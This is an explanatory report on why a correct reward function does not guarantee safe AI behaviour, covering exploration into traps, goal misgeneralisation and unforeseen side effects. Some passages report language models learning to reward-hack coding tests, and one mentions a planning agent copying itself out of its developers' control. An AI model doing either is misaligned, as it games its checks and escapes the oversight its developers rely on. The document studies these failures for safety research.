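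*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent already knows enough to avoid catastrophe, or the agent can get outside help. It objects to the first because a robotic vehicle, for example, can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

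Hutter suggested a more lenient standard that counts the agent's wrong decisions instead of its lost reward. The fatal first step then counts as one mistake, however long the agent spends in hell. He considered this fairer because nobody should take much blame for a decision made with too little information. That is a reasonable way to judge the agent, but it doesn't reduce the loss for anyone who has to live with the result.

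The example rules out guarantees for an agent that starts with no relevant knowledge. If the agent has good evidence that action 1 leads to heaven in 99 cases out of 100, it should take action 1, and its expected loss is only 1% of the total. That safety comes from what the agent knew before it acted, and it may know very little about a truly novel action.

### Exploration that fades

One compromise is to explore a lot at first and less over time. Suppose the agent with four actions picks at random with probability $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$. Its chance of avoiding the fatal action forever is the product of $1 - \varepsilon_t/4$ over all steps. This product is above zero only if the probabilities $\varepsilon_t$ have a finite sum, and in that case the agent makes only a finite number of random choices.

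| Chance of a random action at step $t$ | Expected random actions in 1,000 steps, if nothing kills the agent | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8% | 0 |
| $1/t$ | 7.5 | 15% | 0 |
| $1/t^2$ | 1.6 | 64% | 64% |

The agent in the bottom row has a good chance of living forever, but it learns almost nothing from its random choices. Random exploration picks each of the four actions with equal probability, so a 36% chance of ever picking the fatal action means at most a 36% chance of ever picking the best one. Any change to the schedule that makes the agent more likely to pick the best action at random also makes it more likely to pick the fatal one.

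A schedule can explore enough to kill the agent but still too little for it to learn what its actions do. Exploring with probability $1/t$ leads to certain death in the example, yet Cohen and colleagues point out that it may fail to uncover features of the world that appear only at ever longer intervals. Suppose that one of the four actions has a valuable effect, but only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps are $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \dots$, which add up to 1. Even if the agent survives, there is a 77% chance that it never randomly chooses that action at any of those steps. Exploring more would make it more likely to find such effects, but there can always be rarer ones.

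Better methods choose experiments for the information they provide, which would avoid much of the waste. But an agent that must be sure of finding the best policy still has to try fatal actions.

### What asymptotic optimality demands

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, set a standard that ignores how badly an agent does while it learns and asks only about its performance in the long run. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, and let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from that point on in environment $\mu$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if

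$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

in every environment of some class. In the probabilistic version, this has to happen with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. An agent that meets the weak standard can go on making serious mistakes forever, provided that they become a vanishing fraction of its life.

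The class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including worlds in which the laws of physics change at some future date. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all of these environments, or even in all the deterministic ones. Randomness avoids this problem because an agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring falls towards zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to build an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

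Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best value achievable given the history so far, and that value drops as soon as the agent falls into a trap. In Hutter's hell, every policy collects 0 forever, so the gap between the agent and the best policy is exactly 0 and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this in 2011 and considered it seemingly unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. Asymptotic optimality is therefore much weaker than low regret, which compares the agent with what was possible at the start.

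### Why such an agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that even this weak achievement is incompatible with staying safe in a dangerous world. The proof relies on a "No Heaven" assumption about the true environment. With rewards scaled so that the highest possible value is 1, it assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent never settles permanently into near-perfect rewards. Without this assumption, an agent that had reached such a state might have no reason to explore further. The assumption still allows a perfect reward now and then, even infinitely often.

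The central step is the paper's "Try Everything" lemma, which applies to any strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, such as the robot standing beside the table with a box in its arms, then with probability 1 the agent will carry out every course of action from that situation infinitely often. A course of action here means any behaviour that a program could specify, for any fixed number of steps.

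The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent shoves the table ten times and then never again, although it keeps returning to the same spot. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the eleventh shove, after which every reward is perfect forever. A program could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class. The agent never gives the eleventh shove, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second, it is always one shove away from a value of 1, but its actual value stays below 1 by a lasting margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out stopping after any other finite number of shoves.

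Suppose that, in some situation that keeps recurring, a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. By the lemma, the agent keeps taking that course. Its probability of surviving 500 attempts is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and this falls to zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if such opportunities stop occurring. Cohen and colleagues conclude in their theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

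They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated". They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. On this view, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its other abilities to lose every means of self-destruction. They concede that the word would make no sense for a chess program.

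For the weak standard, the result covers only opportunities that make up a lasting share of the agent's time. It doesn't cover a danger that comes up only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, because those steps become too rare.

The theorem holds for any event, so it also covers harm to other people. If the robot could burn down the house in some recurring situation, it eventually will, unless it loses the ability first. The proof still holds with a perfect reward function. The function specifies how good each outcome is, but to rule out another shove, the agent also has to know that the shove won't lead to an outcome with a perfect score. It can't assume that if it must succeed in every environment.

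### How far the theorem reaches

The proof puts no limit on how long the fatal experiment could take to happen. Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero, so the experiment might come after a billion years, and we can't predict anything about a particular machine from the theorem alone.

The paper's experiments suggest that the danger isn't confined to the distant future. Cohen and colleagues placed Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents in a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. All three agents explored until they fell into traps, whereas Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, did better than any of them. The three agents initially gave each square a 25% chance of being a trap, so they fell in because they were too willing to explore, not because they were unaware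 that traps might exist. The grid is small and has many traps, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

The demand to succeed in every computable environment is a more important limitation. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's forum post about the paper, objected that the agent has to allow for universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know the laws won't change, and so can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen agreed that a best policy for the true environment exists and that one could follow it, but said that people are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics. He added that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

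The commenter is right that the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that ignores far-fetched possibilities. The paper in effect concedes this in another paragraph, where one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Like any sensible person, he gave up asymptotic optimality by never testing the idea, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

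A Bayesian agent also stops exploring, since it explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up to get it. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 forever or starts to give 1 at some unknown step, and the agent considers these equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the beginning has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and accepts a small chance of missing twice the reward forever.

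When asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayesian agents, Cohen replied that almost any policy is the best one under some prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayesian tells us little about how much it will explore. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) supports this with results about AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, which starts by giving some probability to every computable environment. A bias in its prior can persist indefinitely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an agent with a "dogmatic" prior strongly believes it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. As long as the policy's expected rewards don't get too close to zero, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers that the belief is false. A prior with the opposite bias would presumably lead the agent into traps.

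Moldovan and Abbeel drop the demand in another way. Their agent uses only policies from which it could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, wherever someone interrupts it. It must also know the way back. If the return route is equally likely to be the upper path or the left one, a way back certainly exists, but the agent could take the wrong path and never get there. Checking this condition exactly is intractable in general, so they use a stricter one that is easy to check. In their experiments, including one on Martian terrain, the agent explored better than standard methods.

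This improves on random trials. However, the agent uses its own beliefs about the environment to calculate its chance of returning, so it can still fall into a trap that those beliefs leave out.

### Whether agents should explore at all

Cohen concludes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted entity explore for the agent. The paper compares this to how parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck is not, until the child knows which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A commenter made a similar point about toddlers, who become capable adults even though their natural exploration would lead them to electrical sockets and moving cars.

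The advice can't apply to every small experiment, or an agent could never find out which of two safe routes is quicker. It makes sense when an experiment could cause a permanent loss, but someone has to recognise those cases.

Another commenter asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality but still useful. Cohen had no good answer beyond the paper's theorem that an agent can come to do at least as well as its mentor. The commenter tried to find an alternative but kept returning to expected value. If a policy has to do well on average over the environments its designers consider plausible, the best policy is the one that maximises expected value over them, so the choice of policy again depends on which environments they include. Designers can also have an agent assume the worst about untried actions, which makes it avoid traps but also makes it learn less.

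Safety researchers have also disagreed online about whether "safe exploration" refers to one problem or two. In ordinary training, an agent goes through many episodes, and a rule written by its designers adds random or unusual actions so that later episodes go better. An agent can also explore within an episode, for example by opening a door because the reward may be behind it. Some researchers consider these different problems. They argue that an agent exploring within an episode already has a reason to be careful, so its mistakes there show only that it isn't capable enough. That reason doesn't apply to the actions added by the designers' rule, because they are meant to improve later performance at the expense of reward now.

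A perfect reward function affects the two cases differently. An agent deciding whether to open a door will take account of any harm it foresees behind it, whereas the 1% of actions in the earlier example are chosen at random even when the agent foresees harm. Unforeseen harm remains possible in both cases.

Others in that debate expected the boundary to disappear, since people learn without episodes and future agents may too. One participant suggested treating all of an agent's episodes as a single long decision problem and looking for algorithms with low regret, which would have to be safe wherever a catastrophe would dominate the total. That is a sensible definition of the goal, but Hutter's example shows that no algorithm can guarantee low regret without prior knowledge or help. Dividing experience into episodes also obscures some of the harm, since a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car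 stays injured or dead even if the agent starts its next episode in a new vehicle.

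## What training on a correct reward leaves undetermined

Designers can avoid much of the harm from dangerous experiments by training an agent in a safe setting, such as a simulator, and deploying it only once it performs well. But the reward function then scores only what happens in that setting, so even a perfect one gives the agent no information about situations that never came up there.

### Policies that earn the same reward

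Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. Later it has to work on a surface with a vase on it. Nothing in its training determines whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

Suppose one policy steers around vases and another sweeps them aside, but both make coffee in the same way on a clear surface. Let $\pi_1(s)$ and $\pi_2(s)$ be what the two policies do in situation $s$. If $\pi_1(s) = \pi_2(s)$ in every situation that occurs in training, they receive the same training reward under any reward function. A perfect reward function would give a broken vase a very low score, but neither policy receives that score in training if every surface is clear.

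Something other than the reward therefore determines which policy the robot learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) names two such influences. One is the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. The other is chance, for example in the random numbers the network starts with.

The vase is an example of distribution shift. Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training data would solve the problem with vases, but argues that no training can cover everything an agent might meet. The world also changes, so an agent may face a situation that wasn't possible when it was trained.

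Plaut concludes that no reward function, designed or learned in advance, can remove this uncertainty. This holds for a robot that learned from rewards in training and now acts without consulting the reward function. It is too strong for a robot that applies a perfect reward function to its own predictions, since that robot would rate a broken vase as bad.

### The AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small games that test agents for safety problems. Each game has a reward function and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. The paper calls a game a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. In a robustness problem, the agent's failures can't come from a wrong reward.

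The games take place on grids of at most ten by ten squares. In those with a goal square, reaching it gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, which learns to estimate the reward each action will bring, and A2C, which trains a policy directly.

In the lava world game, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The bridge was always in the same place during training, and the researchers moved it up or down one square for the test. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score about 40, while one that pushed against a wall for a whole episode would score −100. In the test, the Rainbow agent averaged −72.5 and the A2C agent −78.5. The agents sometimes ran straight at the lava and sometimes bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

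The agents could see where the lava was, since their input described every square. But the lava had never moved in training, so a policy that ignored its position could earn as much reward as one that checked it. Leike and colleagues note that training on many different lava worlds would have made the test much easier by making it familiar.

The island navigation game tests safe exploration. A robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal without entering the water, and it receives a reading of its distance from the nearest water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could use the reading as a safety limit, so they ignored it.

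In a third robustness game, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5. If it does, 90% of its later actions are random exploration, and it takes much longer to reach the goal. Rainbow drank the whisky because its learning rule estimates an action's value as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards, which is impossible after drinking. With a rule that instead estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, Rainbow learned to leave the flask alone.

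These results are old, the networks had only two hidden layers of 100 nodes each, and the algorithms were not designed for such problems. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but they show that an agent can fail badly even when its reward function is exactly the designers' measure of success.

Leike and colleagues nevertheless thought specification problems deserved higher priority, because an agent can earn more reward by overcoming robustness problems but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. The incentive to become more robust helps if the agent is still learning and can survive its mistakes. It doesn't help once training is over, and an agent that has learned to pursue something other than reward may only get better at pursuing that.

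### The agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

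Moving right had earned the agent as much reward in training as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate of 59% is therefore very weak evidence that the agent was looking for the coin.

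Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. If a policy that ignores the coin still picks up 55% of the randomly placed coins, roughly as in the later experiment, it misses the other 45%, or about 0.9% of all the coins in training. A difference of around 1% in training reward, compared with none when the coin never moved, was apparently enough to favour agents that went for the coin.

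Agents can also learn from new situations without being told what is rewarded there. In the 2023 experiment, a modified agent first explored 50 levels of the new kind without any reward information, then got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. Plaut's research group has taken another approach, using CoinRun agents that can ask for help.

Langosco and colleagues' agents, like Fujimoto and colleagues', learned with the help of a critic. The critic assigned high values to positions at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic assigned the highest value to the position just before the wall, but the policy continued through the wall in all 114 trials. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall and the policy moved right, all of which had always coincided in training.

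In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training rewards did not indicate which they wanted.

### A wrong prediction or a different goal

An agent pursuing the right goal can cause harm because it doesn't know what its action will do. An agent can also cause harm because it has learned a different goal, even if it predicts the result well enough. Plaut describes this as the difference between "trying to be safe and failing" and "not trying to be safe".

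Shah and colleagues produced both failures with the same agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with rewards for correct visits and penalties for wrong ones. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around obstacles and collected one penalty after another.

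The second failure was much worse. The agent that followed its partner scored far below zero in total, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues also consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. They write that the only risk from the other kind of failure is accidents due to incompetence. Such accidents can still be serious. Plaut cites an official investigation that attributed a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian partly to the car's inability to identify someone crossing outside a normal crosswalk.

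An agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal which failure has occurred. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents got reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. It learned continuously in a world that was never reset. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement at chopping increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers prevented trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and the loss was permanent.

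Shah and colleagues interpret this as a learned goal of chopping trees as fast as possible. The agent could equally have been pursuing lasting reward but failed to predict that the trees would run out. Their definition doesn't distinguish between these readings, because it requires only that the agent's behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the agent represent the goal internally.

If we swapped in a perfect reward function, as in the earlier test of the robot vacuum cleaner, the CoinRun agent would go to the coin, provided that it could recognise one. The tree agent would still destroy the forest if it didn't know how trees grow back, so only its failure would count as an unforeseen side effect.

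*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that a perfect reward signal may take too many resources to use throughout training. A model trained to imitate it using fewer resources could score unfamiliar cases too highly, like the learned reward that favoured cat emojis.

Agents that plan ahead have a similar problem. As *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* explains, they generally judge complex plans with a learned value function rather than the true reward function. Training makes the two similar, but they diverge on plans unlike those in training, which are the plans an inventive agent produces. The true reward can correct the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late for some plans, such as one in which the agent copies itself out of its developers' control.

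### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

People often describe reinforcement learning agents as trying to get reward. Some safety researchers think this is a mistake, at least for model-free agents trained by policy gradient methods. In REINFORCE, a simple method of this kind, each action in an episode changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

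Here $a_t$ is the action the agent took in situation $s_t$, $G_t$ is the total reward that followed, and $\alpha$ scales the change. A positive total makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a larger total has a larger effect. The formula uses reward only as a multiplier during training. The trained policy can act without receiving reward, and the formula does not require the policy to represent reward or aim at it.

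On this view, reward shapes an agent's behaviour but may not become its goal. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as noticing rubbish and picking it up. Selecting agents for high reward also selects for everything that always accompanied the reward. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but left them more concerned with food and love than with maximising their descendants.

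Critics reply that training can produce a policy that does pursue reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward during training, but only the right one does afterwards. A simple network that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it. But a network that receives its past rewards as input can learn, during training, a procedure for finding the rewarded lever. It can then switch after perhaps five failures, without any further training. Other agents, such as some game-playing programs, explicitly search for moves with high expected reward.

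The reply shows that a policy trained in this way can pursue reward, but not that it always will. The lever network could learn to switch only if the levers sometimes swapped during training. Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent also had a memory and received its past rewards as input, yet it kept following the bad partner. Its training had never included a partner worth abandoning. So whether an agent responds to reward in new situations also depends on what its training included. Even the lever network needs several failures before it switches, which would be unacceptable if each failure broke a vase.

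Language models have changed the dispute somewhat, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A defender of the first view now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen a model's existing thoughts about getting reward. A model that pursued the reward signal itself would also have a motive for reward tampering, which is another way a correct reward can fail.

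### Larger models trained on correct answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) tested whether language models could learn bad behaviour from good results. The models wrote code, and some of the tests for it were wrong. A model could "hack" a problem by adding a special case just to pass a faulty test.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini an instruction that encouraged hacking and had it write ten solutions to each problem. They kept only solutions that didn't hack, which left 146 examples. They then trained several models on these examples without that instruction. In the comparison condition, which they called standard training, they kept the instruction.

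GPT-4o hacked more often after this training than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less often. But every model hacked more than it did after standard training. The effect can occur even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution.

This probably happened because the examples included the model's reasoning as well as its final code. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one of the researchers reports that the model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning texts and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% of them. Training on these examples reinforced that reasoning along with the correct code.

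This is limited evidence about reward functions, because the models learned by imitating written examples rather than by reinforcement learning. A manual check also found two or three hacks that the language model labelling the solutions had missed. One commenter predicted that most of the increase would disappear if the models were trained only on the final code, and the researcher agreed that this would be a valuable test.

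*Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of open-weight language models, found that models can also learn to hack when as few as 1% of their training examples are hacked solutions. Removing hacked examples, the obvious remedy, would not have helped with the 146 solutions, because their final code was already correct.

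## How far the consequences of an action can be predicted

An agent with a perfect reward function only has to predict that a vase will break, not infer from its training whether a broken vase is bad. It might fail to predict this for several reasons, and more data or computation would remove only some of them.

### Effects missing from the model

In an example from Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything that affects how long the job takes. But the designers didn't consider how pushing the box over a rug would affect the rug, so the robot does this and leaves the rug dirty.

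Suppose the robot describes the room only by its own position and the box's. It then can't distinguish a clean rug from a dirty one, so it would take the same route even with a perfect reward function.

Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that the robot learn from feedback once it is in use. People tell it when it has caused a side effect, or it explores and receives penalties directly. It then learns to predict the penalties and plans a new route. Users also choose how much longer the job may take, since they might prefer some dirt to a robot that takes ten times as long.

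More data can therefore fill this gap, though the robot will dirty a few rugs in the process. The paper covers only side effects that aren't catastrophic, where such damage is acceptable. Its method also requires the robot to represent the things that matter. A robot that records only positions could learn to avoid certain squares, but it would dirty the rug again once somebody moved it.

The data also have to come from the right places. In their earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues note that robot vacuum cleaners were found to catch sleepers' hair only after the product reached Asia. More recordings from homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would probably not have revealed the problem. More computation doesn't help either, because a planner that searches longer with the same model still can't predict an effect the model leaves out.

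### Indirect effects

An agent can know a lot about how a room works and still fail to work out what an action will do there. Researchers encountered this problem early in logical AI, which represents an agent's knowledge as sentences from which the agent draws conclusions. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one such difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969.

Suppose a robot is about to push a table to the wall in a room where a lamp is on. The robot has a rule that pushing the table to the wall puts it there. It can't conclude from this that the lamp will still be on, because the rule doesn't mention lamps. Programmers could add a rule for every fact that an action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take almost 100,000 rules.

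A natural shortcut is to have the robot assume that everything stays as it was unless a rule changes it. When the robot moves a table away from a window, it then predicts that the lamp will stay on, but also that the vase on the table will remain beside the window, in mid-air. Working out such indirect effects is called the ramification problem. The programmers can correct the prediction about the vase by adding a rule that objects move with whatever they stand on. But the table may also pull the lamp's plug out of its socket, and someone may then trip in the dark. The robot needs further rules to predict each of these effects.

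The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. McCarthy's example from 1980 is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and it is always possible to add more conditions. Similarly, pushing the table works only if it isn't screwed to the floor, and is safe for the vase only if no table leg catches on the rug.

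The frame problem has good technical solutions, such as Raymond Reiter's from 1991, which gives each fact a single rule covering everything that can change it. More computation helps with ramifications if the agent already has the relevant rules, because it can then work out that pushing the table will pull out the plug and leave the room dark. If it has no rule about cables, it needs data. Neither data nor computation can complete the list of qualifications. An agent can manage without the full list if it knows how often a push goes wrong for any reason, but it has no record of how often a novel action goes wrong.

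Agents that learn their world models from examples can learn that moving a table also moves the vase on it, without anyone writing that down, but they still need some way to learn about cables.

People sometimes predict the indirect effects of an action nobody has tried. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes John Locke's case against a bill meant to help borrowers by lowering the maximum rate of interest. Locke argued that people would find ways around the law, that borrowers would pay the cost of evading it, and that credit would shrink where people obeyed it. He could reason from how lenders behave, without seeing the new law in action. An agent with good general knowledge could do the same for some of its own novel actions.

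### Small errors that grow

An agent that knows a system's rules exactly can still fail to predict what will happen, because it never measures the starting state exactly. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially.

A standard example is a simple model of an insect population. If $x_t$ is the population in year $t$, as a fraction of the largest possible one, then

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

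Suppose the population starts at 0.3 and the agent measures it as 0.300001. The agent uses the right formula and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

| Year | Actual population | Agent's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

For year 20, the agent predicts that the insects will have almost died out, but they are actually close to their maximum. The error roughly doubles each year on average, so measuring a thousand times more accurately extends accurate prediction by only about ten years. With a starting error of one in a billion, the prediction for year 20 is right to within 0.001, but for year 30 the agent predicts 0.34 and the actual population is 0.95.

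More data therefore only postpones the problem, and more computation removes just the rounding errors. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same behaviour in a simple weather model in the early 1960s. He later argued that the real atmosphere may be even harder to predict, because errors in its smallest movements grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

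Chaos threatens safety less than this suggests, because an agent that can't predict the population in a particular year can still know how often it will be high. For almost any starting point, this population is above 0.9 in about 20% of years. If an agent assigns a 20% probability to a plague of insects, that counts as foreseeing the plague for the purposes of this report.

Any small action might cause or prevent a storm next month. If the agent has no reason to think one more likely than the other, it can ignore both possibilities when it compares its options. Many systems, unlike the weather, aren't chaotic. A ball dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so the agent's errors in predicting its position shrink with time.

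### Outcomes missing from the list

The insect forecaster at least knows what could happen. Most theories of rational choice assume that any decision-maker knows this. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which gave expected-utility reasoning its best-known justification, starts from a list of possible states of the world and a list of consequences.

In Savage's own example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he uses the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelette when the egg is good and no omelette when it is rotten. If he uses the saucer, he protects the other five eggs but has a saucer to wash. To choose, he needs only the probability that the egg is rotten and a value for each result.

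Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. He thought it ridiculous to demand that anyone plan a whole life against every possible state of the world, so people have to work with small worlds. But he couldn't give general rules for choosing them and believed the choice was partly a matter of judgment and experience.

Suppose one of the guests is severely allergic to eggs and this hasn't occurred to the cook. His values can be perfect, so that he ranks the guest's life far above any omelette, and his reasoning in choosing the saucer can be flawless. He will still serve the omelette, because he considered whether the eggs might be rotten but not whether a guest might be allergic to them.

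Economists call this unawareness, and ordinary learning doesn't easily correct it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after evidence $e$ is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

If $P(h)$ is zero, the updated probability is also zero, whatever the evidence, and a possibility that isn't on the list has no probability to update. The cook could sensibly add an entry for "something else" with a probability of 1%, but a perfect reward function can't score that entry because it doesn't describe an outcome.

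More computation helps an agent predict a harm that follows from a combination of facts it already knows. A cook who knows about allergies, for example, could foresee an allergic reaction if he thought for longer. If nobody has discovered the mechanism behind the harm, thinking longer about familiar mechanisms may not be enough. New data may reveal the mechanism, but the harm itself is often the first evidence of it.

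*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* predicts that this will matter for AI systems that do original research. Such a system would do the equivalent of years of human work and have many opportunities to take irreversible actions, and its designers very likely couldn't account for every unknown it would meet. The essay is mainly about AI systems with the wrong goals, but this point also applies to systems with the right ones.

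In 1936, the sociologist Robert K. Merton tried to classify the causes of unanticipated consequences. The most pervasive, according to Econlib, were ignorance and error. By error, Merton chiefly meant assuming that whatever worked before will work again, which is how an agent goes wrong under distribution shift. His third cause, the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting a result so badly that one ignores the action's other effects. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) also lists basic values, which people may act on without considering the results, and public predictions, which can turn out false because people hear them and change their behaviour.

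A perfect reward function would keep immediate interests and basic values from distorting an agent's choices, because it gives every foreseen consequence its proper weight. It would not correct the agent's ignorance or errors, and the agent's predictions would still cause problems whenever people learned of them and reacted. Chopra, in *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*, quotes Merton's view that the most obvious limit on anticipating consequences is "the existing state of knowledge".

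### A bomb and a refrigerant

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15.

About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium then feeds the fusion reaction. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks up lithium-7 as well:

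$$n + {}^{7}\mathrm{Li} \to {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + n$$

This produces more tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fallout from the explosion reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. One of the boat's 23 crew died within months.

Whether or not the bomb should have been tested, nobody intended the extra nine megatons. A faster computer would only have produced the same wrong prediction more precisely, because the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction. Better measurements of how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons would have exposed the mistake, but someone first had to suspect that they were worth making.

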